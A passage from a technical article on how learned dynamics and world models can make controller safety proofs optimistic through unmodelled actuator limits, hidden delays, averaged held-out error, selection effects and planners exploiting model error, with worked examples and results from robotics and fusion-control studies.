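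Part of the cause is the training data, which Zhao and colleagues describe as dominated by successes. *PlayWorld* (2026) trains on robots' autonomous play instead, and reports that other models either drift towards familiar outcomes or produce visibly unrealistic motion when interactions are unfamiliar. Cameras may also miss what matters in contact. Xing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) combine vision with touch in *Physical Canvas*. When they added a training signal that rewards consistent physical states, the average correlation between predicted and real success rates on four tasks rose from 0.602 to 0.885.

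### The states from which no controller can recover

Saturation is easier to analyse, and on the running plant one line of algebra is enough. Take x positive, since the other side is a mirror image. The strongest inward push is −1, so under any controller the next x is at least 1.1x − 1. Subtracting 10 from both sides gives

next x − 10 ≥ 1.1(x − 10).

At x = 10, which is the motor's limit divided by the drift rate (1/0.1), a full push holds the plant in place but can't bring it back. Above 10, the distance beyond 10 grows by at least 10% at every step. The states with |x| at most 10 form the viability kernel, the set of states from which some controller can keep the plant safe forever.

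Short tests show little about this threshold. Under a full push, a system that starts at 9.9 reaches 9.74 after ten steps, and one that starts at 10.1 reaches 10.26. Both changes look small, but the first system returns to the middle, while the second passes 15 at the 42nd step.

The learned plant model has no limit on u, so a controller can bring it back from any starting state. Under u = −0.3x it returns from x = 1,000 to within 15 in 19 steps, starting with a command of magnitude 300. Trying other controllers doesn't reveal the missing limit, since u = −1.1x brings any start to zero in one step. An auditor should be suspicious when a proof can cover starting sets of any size on a machine with a motor of limited strength, and can also compare the largest command in the certified set with the limit on the motor's data sheet.

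Some saturation in the logs may not be enough to correct the model. Suppose the recorded requests are spread evenly between −2 and 2, while the motor delivers at most 1. A straight line fitted to these records gives a push of 0.69 for each unit requested, with no limit. This underestimates the motor for small requests, so a test there would suggest that the model is conservative. At x = 12, however, the controller requests 3.6, and the model predicts a push of 2.5 where the plant gets 1. The model's closed loop is next x = 0.89x, so it still predicts recovery from any starting point. A neural network can fit a curve, so with enough such records it would learn the plateau, but its predictions beyond the largest recorded request depend on how it extrapolates.

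Even a correct formula gives the wrong threshold if it uses the wrong motor limit. If the limit falls from 1 to 0.8, say because the battery is low, the threshold falls from 10 to 8. A proof that uses the rated limit is then optimistic for starts between 8 and 10.

A tyre's sideways force rises with the steering angle, then levels off near the friction coefficient times the load. A car can therefore take a bend of radius R at no more than √(μgR), where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravity. For R = 20 metres, that is 14.0 metres per second with μ = 1.0 and 11.7 with μ = 0.7. Beyond this speed, more steering doesn't tighten the turn, but a model fitted to gentle driving, where force rises in proportion to steering, predicts that it will.

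A wing's lift rises with its angle to the oncoming air until the wing stalls, and then lift falls. A model fitted to ordinary flight gets the sign of this effect wrong beyond the stall angle, so a correction based on it moves lift in the wrong direction.

### Driving with less grip than the model assumed

In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) ran tests on a saturating plant, a simulated small race car with tyres that lose grip, steering that turns at a limited rate and a motor that responds late. They fitted a neural network to the car's motion, using random inputs instead of logs from a controller. A planner proposes commands, and a safety filter changes them where a learned barrier function requires it.

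Their barrier function applies the idea of the recoverable set. A state counts as safe only if at least one of 22 emergency manoeuvres, simulated on the learned model with actuator limits, avoids the obstacle for 1.5 seconds. This reclassified 0.34% of the states outside the obstacle as unsafe below 1 metre per second and 4.37% above 4 metres per second. The labels can be wrong if the learned model that simulates the manoeuvres is inaccurate. In the running example, a model without the motor's limit would mark every state as recoverable.

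In the experiments, a filter whose barrier was valid for the wrong dynamics also made the car much less safe than having no filter. Vamsi and colleagues based this filter on a simpler vehicle model with no tyre saturation or actuator lag. On 200 track layouts at 3.5 metres per second, the car collided or left the track once with the planner alone and 58 times with this filter. At 4.0 metres per second, the counts were 12 and 70. With the learned filter, the count was zero at both speeds.

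Vamsi and colleagues then lowered the plant's friction without retraining anything. All the learned models assumed a friction coefficient of 1.0. The car drove at 4.0 metres per second on 16 layouts.

| Plant's friction | Unsafe, planner alone | Unsafe, with filter | Reached the goal, planner alone | Reached the goal, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 11 |

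The filter degraded less than the planner, and one likely reason is its built-in margin. The filter limits the car's predicted sideways acceleration to 0.8 of the grip available at a friction coefficient of 1.0. That limit is within the real grip at 0.85 but exceeds it at 0.70, where the one unsafe run occurred. Vamsi and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and 16 layouts are too few to settle it. Even the difference between 7 and 1 gave a p-value of 0.07.

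The result also doesn't prove safety at lower friction. The filter may relax its barrier conditions when it can't meet them, and it did so on 0.16% of steps at the original friction, 1.4% at 0.85 and 1.0% at 0.70. It never relaxes the actuator limits, which are fixed bounds on the command. In a separate benchmark, an earlier method that only penalised excessive commands during training stayed within the limits in 53% of episodes, although it reached the goal more often (89% against 71%).

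The learned filter failed at 6 metres per second. The front tyre saturated, the computed effect of steering on the distance to the wall changed sign, and the filter steered the car into the wall. Vamsi and colleagues conclude that fixing this needs a filter that looks several steps ahead, and that a larger set of emergency manoeuvres or a more precise barrier wouldn't be enough.

### How a small delay changes stability

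A controller that acts on old information can destabilise a plant that it would otherwise control well. The simplest example is

x′(t) = −K x(t − T),

where x′ is the rate of change of x, K is the controller's gain and T is the delay. Without delay, any positive K brings x to zero, and a larger K does so faster. With delay, the controller keeps pushing for T seconds after x has crossed zero, so x can overshoot.

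At the limiting gain, x swings forever at a constant size. Substituting x(t) = cos(ωt) into x′(t) = −K x(t − T) gives −ω sin(ωt) = −K cos(ωt − ωT). This holds at every moment if ωT = π/2 and K = ω, so the limit is KT = π/2. Below that value the swings die out, and above it they grow.

Suppose the learned model has a delay of 0.05 seconds and the plant has a delay of 0.12 seconds. The model is stable for gains K up to 31, but the plant is stable only up to 13. With K = 20, oscillations in the model shrink by more than three quarters in each cycle. On the plant, they triple every 0.43-second cycle, so a 1 mm oscillation grows to a metre in less than three seconds.

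Averaging delays produces the same kind of error. If half the recordings come from a machine with a delay of 0.05 seconds and half from one with a delay of 0.12 seconds, a model that learns the average, 0.085 seconds, allows gains up to 18, which is too high for the slower machine.

Stability is also a weaker requirement than safety. In the running example without the limit on u, the state still settles eventually under the controller u = −0.3x if the delay is at most four steps. But with a delay of three steps, a state that starts at 12 passes 15, as the first section showed.

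### How delay disappears from the logs

Ordinary data preparation can unintentionally remove delay from a learned plant model. Suppose a plant has 0.12 seconds of delay, with 0.05 from the motor and 0.07 from the sensor and its processing. An engineer who wants an accurate record of the motion subtracts 0.07 seconds from the sensor's time stamps. The correction is legitimate, but a model fitted to the corrected log learns only the motor's delay of 0.05 seconds. On the machine, the controller still receives readings that are 0.07 seconds old. If the proof assumes that the controller receives the current state, it omits more than half of the delay.

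Resampling the log to a common time step invites another mistake. Suppose each command on the running plant takes effect one step late, so that

next x = 1.1x + previous u.

After adding test signals, the engineer fits the usual formula using the present command u instead of the previous one. The fit is poor because the present command has no effect on the next state. The engineer mistakes this for a logging fault and moves the column of commands down by one row. Every record, including the held-out ones, now satisfies next x = 1.1x + u exactly. The shifted data no longer show the delay, but the controller's next command will still take effect one step late.

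Under u = −kx, and ignoring the limit on u, the model is stable for k between 0.1 and 2.1. In the plant, next x = 1.1x − k × previous x. Solutions that multiply by z at each step satisfy z² − 1.1z + k = 0. The product of the two roots is k, so at least one root has size 1 or more once k reaches 1. The plant is therefore stable only for k between 0.1 and 1. At k = 1.5, x in the model shrinks to 0.4 of its size at each step, with alternating sign, while the plant's swings grow by about 22% per step.

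To prevent this, engineers should keep the log on the controller's clock, recording each command when the controller issued it and each reading when the controller received it. They can then give the model several past commands as inputs, each with its own coefficient. In the example, the present command would get a coefficient of 0 and the previous one a coefficient of 1, which shows the delay. The method needs test signals, because without them the past states determine the past commands. It also adds to the verifier's work, because each past command becomes an extra state variable in the proof. With steps of 0.02 seconds, a delay of 0.12 seconds adds six.

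A simpler check is to send the machine a sudden command and time how long the controller's readings take to respond. An engineer unsure of the result should round the delay up in the equation above, because a longer delay only lowers the gain that the proof allows.

Some controllers compensate for delay by forecasting the state when the command will take effect. Vamsi and colleagues cite recent work that combines such forecasts with barrier functions. But the forecast also depends on a model, and if the model's delay is 0.05 seconds while the plant's is 0.12 seconds, the forecast would extend less than half as far ahead as it should.

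## Why accuracy on held-out data does not show the fault

Engineers usually check a learned plant model by its average error on recordings held out from training. A low held-out error shows that the model generalizes beyond its training examples, and it is often the only evidence of accuracy that comes with a safety proof. But the average can be low even when the model is optimistic at the edge of the certified set.

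### Held-out data have the same gaps

In the running example, every record the engineer could hold out lies between −3 and 3, where the model is exact. The held-out error is therefore zero, although the model is wrong by 2.6 at x = 12. Recording ten times as many runs under the same controller or using a different random split wouldn't change this.

You, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* that if no state is more than w times as common in use as in the held-out data, the mean squared error in use is at most w times the held-out error. If some states in use never occur in the held-out data, the held-out error gives no bound on the error in use.

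Suppose the engineer keeps the old model, and 1% of the held-out records come from special tests that cover −12 to 12 evenly, while the rest lie between −3 and 3. Any state is then at most 100 times as likely in an even draw from the certified set as in the held-out data. The root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) is 0.13 on the held-out records, so over the certified set it is at most ten times that, or 1.3, which is in fact its true value. But the engineer sees only the 0.13, which could be mistaken for sensor noise, and the proof depends on the error at the edge, which is 2.6.

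A study of fusion control also found that a trained network's error on held-out data can fall while its error on other kinds of run rises. A tokamak confines hot plasma with magnetic coils. In *From Forecasting to Feedback*, Shi, Ding and colleagues (2026) used a physics solver as the plant and trained networks to imitate it. Their narrowest set of recordings kept both the plasma's physical parameters and the target current fixed. As this set grew from 500 runs to 5,000, the network's error on held-out runs of the same kind fell from 0.345 to 0.135, while its average error on three wider kinds of run rose from 0.960 to 1.060. An engineer with only the narrow recordings would have seen the error more than halve and would not have seen the rise.

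### What an average does to a rare error

Held-out data that do include the edge usually include little of it. Suppose a model's error is 0.02 on ordinary states, and on the 0.1% of samples near the boundary the plant moves 0.5 further outwards than predicted. The mean squared error is

0.999 × 0.02² + 0.001 × 0.5² = 0.00065,

so the root-mean-square error is 0.0255. Without the boundary samples it would be 0.020. An error 25 times the usual size has moved the reported figure by half a hundredth. The average absolute error, another common measure, barely moves, from 0.0200 to 0.0205.

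Held-out error can also lead the engineer to pick the wrong model. It would favor this model over a second one with an error of 0.026 everywhere, although the second model's error at the boundary is 19 times smaller. With a margin of 0.3 at the boundary, a proof on the second model would hold for the plant, but a proof on this one would not. A held-out set of 1,000 independent samples also has a 37% probability of containing no boundary samples.

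An average error can hide such differences when the test set contains few failures. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven robot world models on 100 successful and 100 failed runs. One measure was how far the robot's motion in the generated video departed from the commanded actions. For a model called OSCAR, this error was 0.445 on successes and 60% higher, 0.712, on failures, with an average of 0.579. If failures had made up 2% of the test, the average would have been 0.450, only about 1% above the error on successes alone.

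Squaring an error also removes its sign, which the safety condition depends on because only outward error uses up the margin. A model that errs by 0.02 outwards at every step has the same root-mean-square error as one whose errors alternate between 0.02 outwards and 0.02 inwards. If nothing pulls the plant back, the first model is off by 1.0 after 50 steps, while the second is never off by more than 0.02. When the sensor is noisy, the milder of two models can get the better held-out score, as in the earlier growth-factor example.

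You and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for planners, programs that try out many action sequences on a model and execute the one with the lowest predicted cost. They call a plan that the model rates as good but is actually bad a hole. A model with no error on its data can still have holes of any depth elsewhere. Their inequality has one term for underestimated costs and another for overestimating the cost of the best plan, although they write that only underestimates do harm. Overestimating that cost makes the planner miss a good plan, which lowers performance, but only underestimates matter for safety.

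### A two per cent error that destabilises a plant

Even an error that is small everywhere in a test can be fatal, because a test on recordings follows the recorded inputs, while on the machine the controller reacts to the plant's output. Skelton's *Sensitivity, Optimal Scaling, and Minimum Roundoff Errors in Flexible Structure Models* gives a compact example in a tutorial on model error.

The model is y′ = −y + u, where y is the measured output, y′ its rate of change and u the input. When u is held at 1, y climbs towards 1 and covers most of the distance in two or three seconds. The plant is the same except that the input first passes through two fast lags, which might represent the motor and the sensor. A lag follows its input gradually, and each of these covers about 63% of a sudden change in the first 0.01 seconds. The plant's transfer function is 1/((1 + s)(1 + 0.01s)²), and the model's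 is 1/(1 + s). Skelton notes that ignoring such fast lags is common practice.

If an engineer sends both systems the same constant push, their outputs never differ by more than 0.019, or 1.9% of the final value. Most engineers would accept that model. Now let a controller apply u = −Ky, where K is the gain. The model becomes y′ = −(1 + K)y, which returns to zero for every positive K, and faster for larger K. Eliminating the two lags from the plant's equations gives

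0.0001y‴ + 0.0201y″ + 1.02y′ + (1 + K)y = 0.

As in the delay example, y = cos(ωt) must solve this equation at the limit of stability. The sine terms require 0.0001ω² = 1.02, so ω² = 10,200. The cosine terms require 1 + K = 0.0201 × 10,200 = 205, so the plant is stable only for K below about 204. At K = 300, any disturbance in the model shrinks to about a third of its size in 3.3 milliseconds. The plant instead oscillates, with each cycle 56% larger than the last, so a 1 mm oscillation grows past 4 metres within a second unless something saturates or breaks.

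Faster lags make the model more accurate, but they don't remove the problem:

| Time constant of each fast lag | Largest gap after a constant push | Model stable for | Plant stable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 14.7% | every K | K below 24 |
| 0.01 s | 1.9% | every K | K below 204 |
| 0.001 s | 0.2% | every K | K below 2,004 |

Skelton's first modelling principle is that arbitrarily small modelling errors can lead to arbitrarily bad closed-loop performance. However accurate the model is in the test, there is some gain at which the model is stable and the plant isn't. Skelton considers the model good enough when the gain K is well below 1/(4ε), where ε is the fast time constant. For ε = 0.01, 1/(4ε) is 25. The same 1.9% error is therefore harmless at a gain of 5 and disastrous at 300, and the engineer can't tell from the test result which case applies.

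The number of lags matters too. With one fast lag instead of two, the plant would oscillate at high gain but stay stable. An engineer can hardly tell one lag from two from the output after a constant push, especially if the sensor is noisy.

### Large errors that do no harm

Skelton's second principle is the converse, that large errors in a test without feedback need not produce large errors under feedback. His example pairs a stable plant with an unstable model. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, which borrows its models from a textbook by Åström and Murray, supplies a pair that is easy to work through:

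y′ = −y + 100u and y′ = y + 100u.

If the plants y′ = −y + 100u and y′ = y + 100u both start at y = 1 with no input, after five seconds the first is at 0.007 and the second at 148. Either would fail a held-out test on such runs as a model of the other. Under the controller u = −y, the equations become y′ = −101y and y′ = −99y, and the two plants behave almost the same.

Whether such an error is harmless depends on its direction and on the controller. If the second equation is the model and the first is the plant, the model is pessimistic, and any gain that stabilises the model also stabilises the plant. If the roles are reversed, the model is optimistic, and under the weak controller u = −0.005y the model is stable but the plant follows y′ = 0.5y and grows. With the controller at full strength, the same error is harmless because the controller's effect is fifty times larger than the difference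 between the equations.

Skelton goes further and shows that a good controller can come from a very poor model. He replaces 1/(1 + s) with 1/(1 + 0.01s), a model he calls absurd, which settles a hundred times faster. Both models give exactly the same optimal gain for every trade-off between control effort and error. This leads to his third principle, that errors measured without the controller, and bounds on those errors, generally don't contain enough information for successful control design, because they leave out the input the plant will receive.

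Skelton concludes that a model can only be appropriate for a particular controller, and that engineers have to develop the two together. He also writes that mathematics can never prove a physical plant stable, because it always concerns a model. An engineer can claim at most that the model stays stable for a stated range of parameters or size of error. A held-out score provides neither the range nor the error bound, because it is an average over past inputs.

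### Objective mismatch

Skelton worked with formulas on paper. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) contains the clearest early experiments with neural networks. In model-based reinforcement learning, a network learns to predict the plant, and a planner uses the network to choose actions that earn a high reward. Training improves the prediction score in the hope that the reward will also improve. Lambert and colleagues call it objective mismatch when the reward doesn't.

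They trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot, and compared each model's likelihood (a score that rewards accurate predictions) with the reward a planner earned using that model. On data from expert runs, higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward, though with wide scatter. They found no clear trend on data covering the whole state space.

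That second result suggests that widening the held-out set is a poor remedy if accuracy is still averaged over it. The wider set contains many states that never matter to the task, and the average gives them the same weight as the few that do. Average accuracy can also hide a fault in a safety proof when the test set matches the certified set exactly, because the proof can fail at one state on the edge of the set while the model is very accurate on average over the rest.

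Lambert and colleagues also showed that a small change to a model can make control much worse without lowering the model's likelihood. They took a cart-pole model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, searching for changes that lowered the reward but not the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood slightly improved. The planned inputs looked much the same before and after, apart from one peak about 25 steps into the run. Ordinary training doesn't search for such changes, so the experiment proves only that such models exist. But it does mean that an engineer can't infer control performance from the likelihood.

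Their training curves are more encouraging. When they trained on data from the whole state space, the error on data from the controller's own runs began to rise before the reward fell, so testing on the states the controller visits gave an early warning. Giving more weight in training to states near an expert's path helped when data were scarce. Training only on states too close to that path made performance worse, because the model had not learned what happens after small departures from it.

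Later research has also weighted errors by their consequences. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) reviews several such losses, including one that scales prediction error by how steeply the expected future reward changes with the state. A safety version could scale the error by the slope of the barrier function, which would favor accuracy where the margin is thin. But if the loss squared the scaled error, it would still treat inward and outward errors alike.

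The mismatch has persisted in recent models:

- In the simulated landing task LunarLander, *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) reports that validation loss and multi-step prediction error keep improving during training, while the reward under control may rise, peak and then collapse.
- *History, Adaptation, and Hidden Gain* (2026) reports that longer training made a learned predictor a worse controller of a synthetic population of neurons. The paper tests the explanation that the strength of the input had shifted and the network's response to its input did not keep up.
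- You and colleagues trained the same model from several random starting points. The planners' success rates differed by up to fourteen points, but one-step validation error was essentially uncorrelated with them. An accuracy score measured on states that the planner could reach did track success.
- *DynSSM* (2026), a model of vehicle dynamics, gave faster simulated laps than its competitors without the lowest error on every prediction measure.

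The theorem by You and colleagues shows that held-out error places no limit on the error elsewhere. They overstate it by presenting the missing correlation as a consequence, since the two errors could still rise and fall together in practice, and partly did on Lambert and colleagues' expert data. Most of these studies also measure reward, which mixes safety with speed and precision.

The tokamak study comes closer to measuring safety because it records when a run has to stop early. Shi and colleagues trained one controller in each of four learned models and ran each controller on the physics solver under six conditions. A complete run lasts 400 steps, or 0.4 seconds.

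| What varied in the recordings | Prediction error | Runs completed | Average share of the run reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.829 | 4 of 6 | 88.5% |
| Physical parameters | 0.708 | 5 of 6 | 99.0% |
| Target current | 0.654 | 5 of 6 | 94.7% |
| Both | 0.381 | 5 of 6 | 90.5% |

The model with the highest error produced the controller that completed the fewest runs, so accuracy was relevant. The other three controllers each failed one run, and those from more accurate models failed sooner. In order of falling prediction error, the failed runs reached 94.2%, 68.2% and 43.2% of the full length. This order may be partly luck, because the study tested one controller per model with one run per condition. Two of the networks also received the physical parameters as an input. The study still shows that the most accurate model does not always give the safest controller.

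### Image quality and altered actions

For world models that generate video, held-out accuracy usually means image quality. A common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the generated images with the recorded ones pixel by pixel. PSNR is measured in decibels, and a higher value means a smaller squared error.

Held-out accuracy barely reflected a serious fault in DreamTrue, the robot world model from the last section. Li and colleagues measured PSNR on 800 held-out episodes before and after they trained the model further on altered actions. It rose from 22.66 to 23.06, which corresponds to a squared pixel error about 9% lower. The same training cut the share of videos with implausible interactions under altered actions from 48% to 6%. An engineer could hardly have detected the fault or its reduction from the PSNR scores alone.

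The comparison with four other world models is just as striking:

| Model | PSNR, recorded actions | Implausible interactions, altered actions |
|---|---|---|
| EnerVerse-AC | 19.17 | 48.12% |
| DreamDojo | 19.27 | 16.25% |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 19.91 | 7.50% |
| Genie Envisioner | 20.72 | 54.38% |
| DreamTrue before the further training | 22.66 | 48.12% |
| DreamTrue after it | 23.06 | 6.25% |

Of the four other models, Genie Envisioner had the best images and the most implausible interactions. The first version of DreamTrue had about half the squared pixel error of GE-Sim 2.0 but more than six times as many implausible interactions. An engineer who chose between those two by image quality would have picked the worse model for any question about contact.

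Accuracy is averaged over the whole picture, as described above, and a cup or a gripper fingertip fills only a small part of it. A model can therefore draw the table, the wall and the arm correctly, get the cup wrong, and still score well. Held-out episodes also follow recorded actions, which mostly work when successes dominate the training data. Ordinary held-out data leave out altered actions like those tested in the experiments with CureWM.

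These defect rates still show only whether a video looks physically possible, and not whether it shows the true outcome.

### Success rates that agree while failures differ

Many engineers judge a world model by the success rates it predicts, reasoning that a model which gets outcomes right must have the important physics right. WorldFailBench, the benchmark that exposed the flattened failure boundaries in the last section, also tests this reasoning. Zhang and colleagues ran five robot policies on 20 simulated two-armed tasks, with 50 runs per policy and task, and then ran the same policies inside seven world models. Two experts labelled the stage at which each failed run went wrong, such as reaching, grasping or placing.

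Of the seven world models, DW05 tracked success rates best, with a correlation of 0.597 with the reference simulator across the five policies, averaged over tasks. Its correlation was only 0.052 for how often failures occurred at each stage, and the seven models ranged from −0.123 to 0.095 on this measure. When Zhang and colleagues reran the simulator with the same policies and starting scenes, the results agreed with the first runs at 0.942 for success rates and 0.903 for stages, so randomness in the runs explains little of the gap.

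In one task, a policy called FastWAM had to arrange blocks by size. In the simulator, 66% of its runs failed while grasping the smallest block and 16% while placing it. In the world model DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer who relied on DreamDojo would have worked on placing instead of grasping. The difference can matter more for a safety claim, because a block that falls from the gripper creates different hazards from one that never leaves the table.

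The models also mixed up kinds of failure. Zhang and colleagues separated planning failures, such as reaching for the wrong object, from execution failures, such as dropping the right one. The models' predicted rates of these failures were off by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average, compared with 6.1 points between repeated runs of the simulator.

In this benchmark, the model with the best agreement on outcomes had almost no agreement on where the failures happened. But a correlation of 0.597 is weak, and four of the seven models had success-rate correlations below 0.05, so these results don't show that success rates can agree well while everything else is wrong.

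### What a good ranking establishes

Some world models predict success rates much better, and their results are the strongest evidence against the argument above. Tu and colleagues tested their model, HF-WM, on six policies from RoboArena, a public leaderboard for robots tested in the real world, with 90 matched sessions for each policy. HF-WM received the first image of each session and the actions the policy took, and it generated a video of what followed. The language model GPT-5 then judged from the video whether the task had succeeded. Across the six policies, predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983 and differed by an average of 2.41 percentage points. The only ranking error was a predicted tie between two policies whose real results differed by a single success.

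A team with several candidate policies and little time on real robots could use such a model to discard the weak ones. The result also shows that averages can be reliable when the test conditions match the conditions of use. HF-WM's further training on perturbed actions probably helps, since the model lost little accuracy on failed runs, while most of the comparison models lost considerably more.

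The result depends on HF-WM receiving actions that the policy had already chosen without reacting to the model's predictions. Those actions can contain hints about the outcome, because a robot that misses a cup may go back and try again. A safety proof about a closed loop has no such hints, because the controller must respond to the states that the model predicts.

Rank correlation also does not measure what a proof needs. It ignores any constant shift, so a model that overstated every policy's success rate by ten points would still score 1.0. Even without an overall shift, errors in opposite directions can cancel. Over 240 simulated runs, DreamTrue's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.937 with the simulator, and its predicted success rate was only 0.42 points too high on average. Yet it predicted success in 12 of the 144 runs that failed and failure in 11 of the 96 that succeeded. The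 average error was small because these two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled. The comparison model, Ctrl-World, predicted success in 26 of the 144 failed runs.

A model can rank controllers perfectly on the running plant and still be wrong about the safety of all of them. For example, the controllers u = −0.15x, u = −0.2x and u = −0.3x can be ranked by how fast each brings the plant back from starts within 3. The motor never reaches its limit from these starts, so the model predicts every return exactly and ranks the controllers correctly. The model also predicts that each controller is safe from every start within 12, but on the plant all three lose control from every start beyond 10.

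Rankings usually rest on too few runs to support a strong safety claim. If a policy completed 90 sessions without failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3.3%, at 95% confidence. Even a perfect world model would reproduce those 90 successes, so the comparison would not distinguish a policy that fails once in 40 runs from one that fails once in a million.

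## When the controller is chosen with the model's help

The controller in the running example, u = −0.3x, was chosen before anyone fitted a model. Engineers often fit the model first and use it to choose the controller, by trying many controllers on it, planning with it or training a policy inside it. If they then use the same model for the safety proof, the proof tends to be optimistic even if the model errs inwards as often as outwards, because the search tends to select controllers that the model's errors make look safe.

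### Picking the best of many candidates

Suppose an engineer has n candidate controllers that all have the same true margin on the plant. The margin computed on the model is the true margin plus an error, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. For a controller picked in advance, the computed margin is right on average. But the engineer keeps the controller with the largest computed margin, which here is simply the one with the largest error in its favour. On average the model overrates it by the following amounts:

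| Candidates | Average overrating of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56s |
| 10 | 1.54s |
| 100 | 2.51s |
| 1,000 | 3.24s |

If s is 0.5 and every candidate has a true margin of −0.5, all of them are unsafe, yet the best of ten appears to have a margin of about +0.27 and the best of 100 about +0.75.

According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), Smith and Winkler introduced this effect as the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives it from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies the same argument to robot policies trained on a finite sample of randomly varied simulators and concludes that training systematically overestimates their performance.

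The overrating is largest when all the candidates have the same true margin. If the true margins vary with a standard deviation of 3s, the best-looking of 100 candidates is usually one of the better ones, and the overrating falls to 0.79s.

Correlated errors also weaken the effect. Similar controllers visit similar states, so a model's errors for them tend to be similar. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.75, the overrating halves, to 0.77s for ten candidates and 1.25s for 100, because selection acts only on the part of the error that differs between candidates. But the shared part remains in every margin. For example, a model that omits the motor's limit overrates every controller that commands more than the motor can deliver, however few candidates the engineer tries.

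The same arithmetic applies to a search that tries controllers until one passes the verifier. Suppose every candidate is unsafe, with a true margin of −2s. A candidate passes if the model overestimates its margin by more than 2s, which happens 2.3% of the time. Ten tries give a 21% chance of a false certificate, and 100 tries give a 90% chance, even though the verifier's results are always correct for the model. If one candidate in ten is instead safe, with a true margin of +2s, 17% of the controllers that pass are unsafe. If only one in 100 is safe, 70% are unsafe. A judge should therefore ask how many controllers failed before this one passed.

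### Searches that lead to the model's errors

Selection does harm even when the model's errors are random. When the errors follow a pattern, an optimiser can pick the very controller for which they are worst. Suppose the engineer uses the model fitted to the logs under u = −0.3x, with a = 0.734 and b = −0.220, to find the gain k between 0 and 1 that brings x back fastest. The result is k = 0, which leaves the motor off. On the plant, k = 0 is the worst gain in that range and k = 1 is the best.

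*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives a similar example for decisions such as medical treatments. The outcome rises in proportion to the size of the treatment, then drops steeply to zero at the end of the range. If the drop takes up the last 1% of the range, a straight line fitted to unlimited, evenly spread data has a typical error of 6% of the best outcome. But the optimiser picks the full treatment, for which the line predicts 99.5% of the best outcome and the true result is zero.

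In *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues tested this on simulated robots. Their planner tries random inputs on a learned model and keeps those that lead towards the goal. One version stays near the training data and accepts a step only if a feedback controller could correct for the model's error there. The comparison version has neither restriction.

For a quadrotor, the training positions lay in a box two units wide. Over 100 pairs of start and goal, the largest gap between the planned and actual state averaged 0.003 with the checks and 10.59 without them. Feedback made the unchecked plans worse, presumably because the controller computed its corrections from the same wrong model. Without feedback, this average was 4.29 for the unchecked plans. With obstacles, the checked planner had no collisions in 500 runs, while an unchecked plan ended in a collision. In another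 test, a seven-jointed arm had to move from below a table to above it. It had no collisions in 20 checked runs, but an unchecked plan drove it into the table.

Knuth and colleagues suspect that the unchecked planner found plans for the arm about nine times faster because it "exploits poor dynamics" away from the data. Speed is weak evidence for this, since the unchecked planner was about nine times slower on the quadrotor. The unchecked planner also lacked two checks, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the damage came from model error alone.

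Chou and colleagues, whose error bound grows with distance from the training data, write that a planner "can and will exploit errors" in a learned model. They counted the trials in which a simulated system left the tube of states around its plan that the error bound allowed:

| System | Trials | Near the data, growing bound | Anywhere, largest training error as bound | Anywhere, growing bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
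| Car | 50 | 0 | 48 | 43 |
| Quadrotor | 65 | 0 | 32 | 65 |
| Rope with ten links | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

The growing bound failed away from the data because the researchers had estimated its growth rate only near the data. In one rope task, the planner with a fixed bound and no restriction on where it could go returned an unrealistic plan, and the rope went out of control as soon as execution began.

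Policies trained inside a world model can exploit its errors in the same way. In *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model, RLA-WM, on recorded videos and then trained robot policies entirely inside it. They tested for false successes by adding drifting noise to the actions in successful recordings of a robot pushing a T-shaped block to a target, then replaying those actions in both the simulator and RLA-WM. At a noise level of 0.01, 24.0% succeeded in the simulator and 84.8% in RLA-WM. A policy trained only in RLA-WM could therefore earn reward for many action sequences that fail in the simulator.

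The evidence that trained policies actually did so is weaker. Training started from a policy that imitates demonstrations and could change each joint command only up to a limit. The starting policy succeeded in 18.0% of simulator runs. The trained policies averaged 22.8% with a limit of 0.05 radians and 14.0% with a limit of 0.25 radians. The researchers attribute the lower average to drift into the model's errors. But with no limit the average was 22.7%, so a looser limit doesn't always lead to worse results.

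### New controllers visit new states

Held-out recordings come from the old controller, and a new one changes which states the plant visits. Suppose the running plant has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Under the old controller, u = −0.3x, x settles to a standard deviation of 0.17 around zero, and |x| exceeds 0.5 only 0.27% of the time. Under a weaker new controller, u = −0.15x, the standard deviation is 0.32, and |x| exceeds 0.5 about 12% of the time. An average over the old held-out logs therefore gives those states about one forty-fourth of the weight they have under the new controller.

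A new controller also changes the inputs, so old logs recorded without test signals contain almost none of the state-input pairs that the new proof relies on. Chou and colleagues add that a poor tracking controller lets the system reach more states and so encounter larger model errors. The relevant error therefore depends on the controller, so an engineer can't measure it once and reuse the result for every controller.

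### Fresh data from the plant

The most direct remedy is to run the chosen controller on the plant, add the recordings to the training data, refit the model and search again. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes DayDreamer, a robot-learning system that does this continuously on physical robots.

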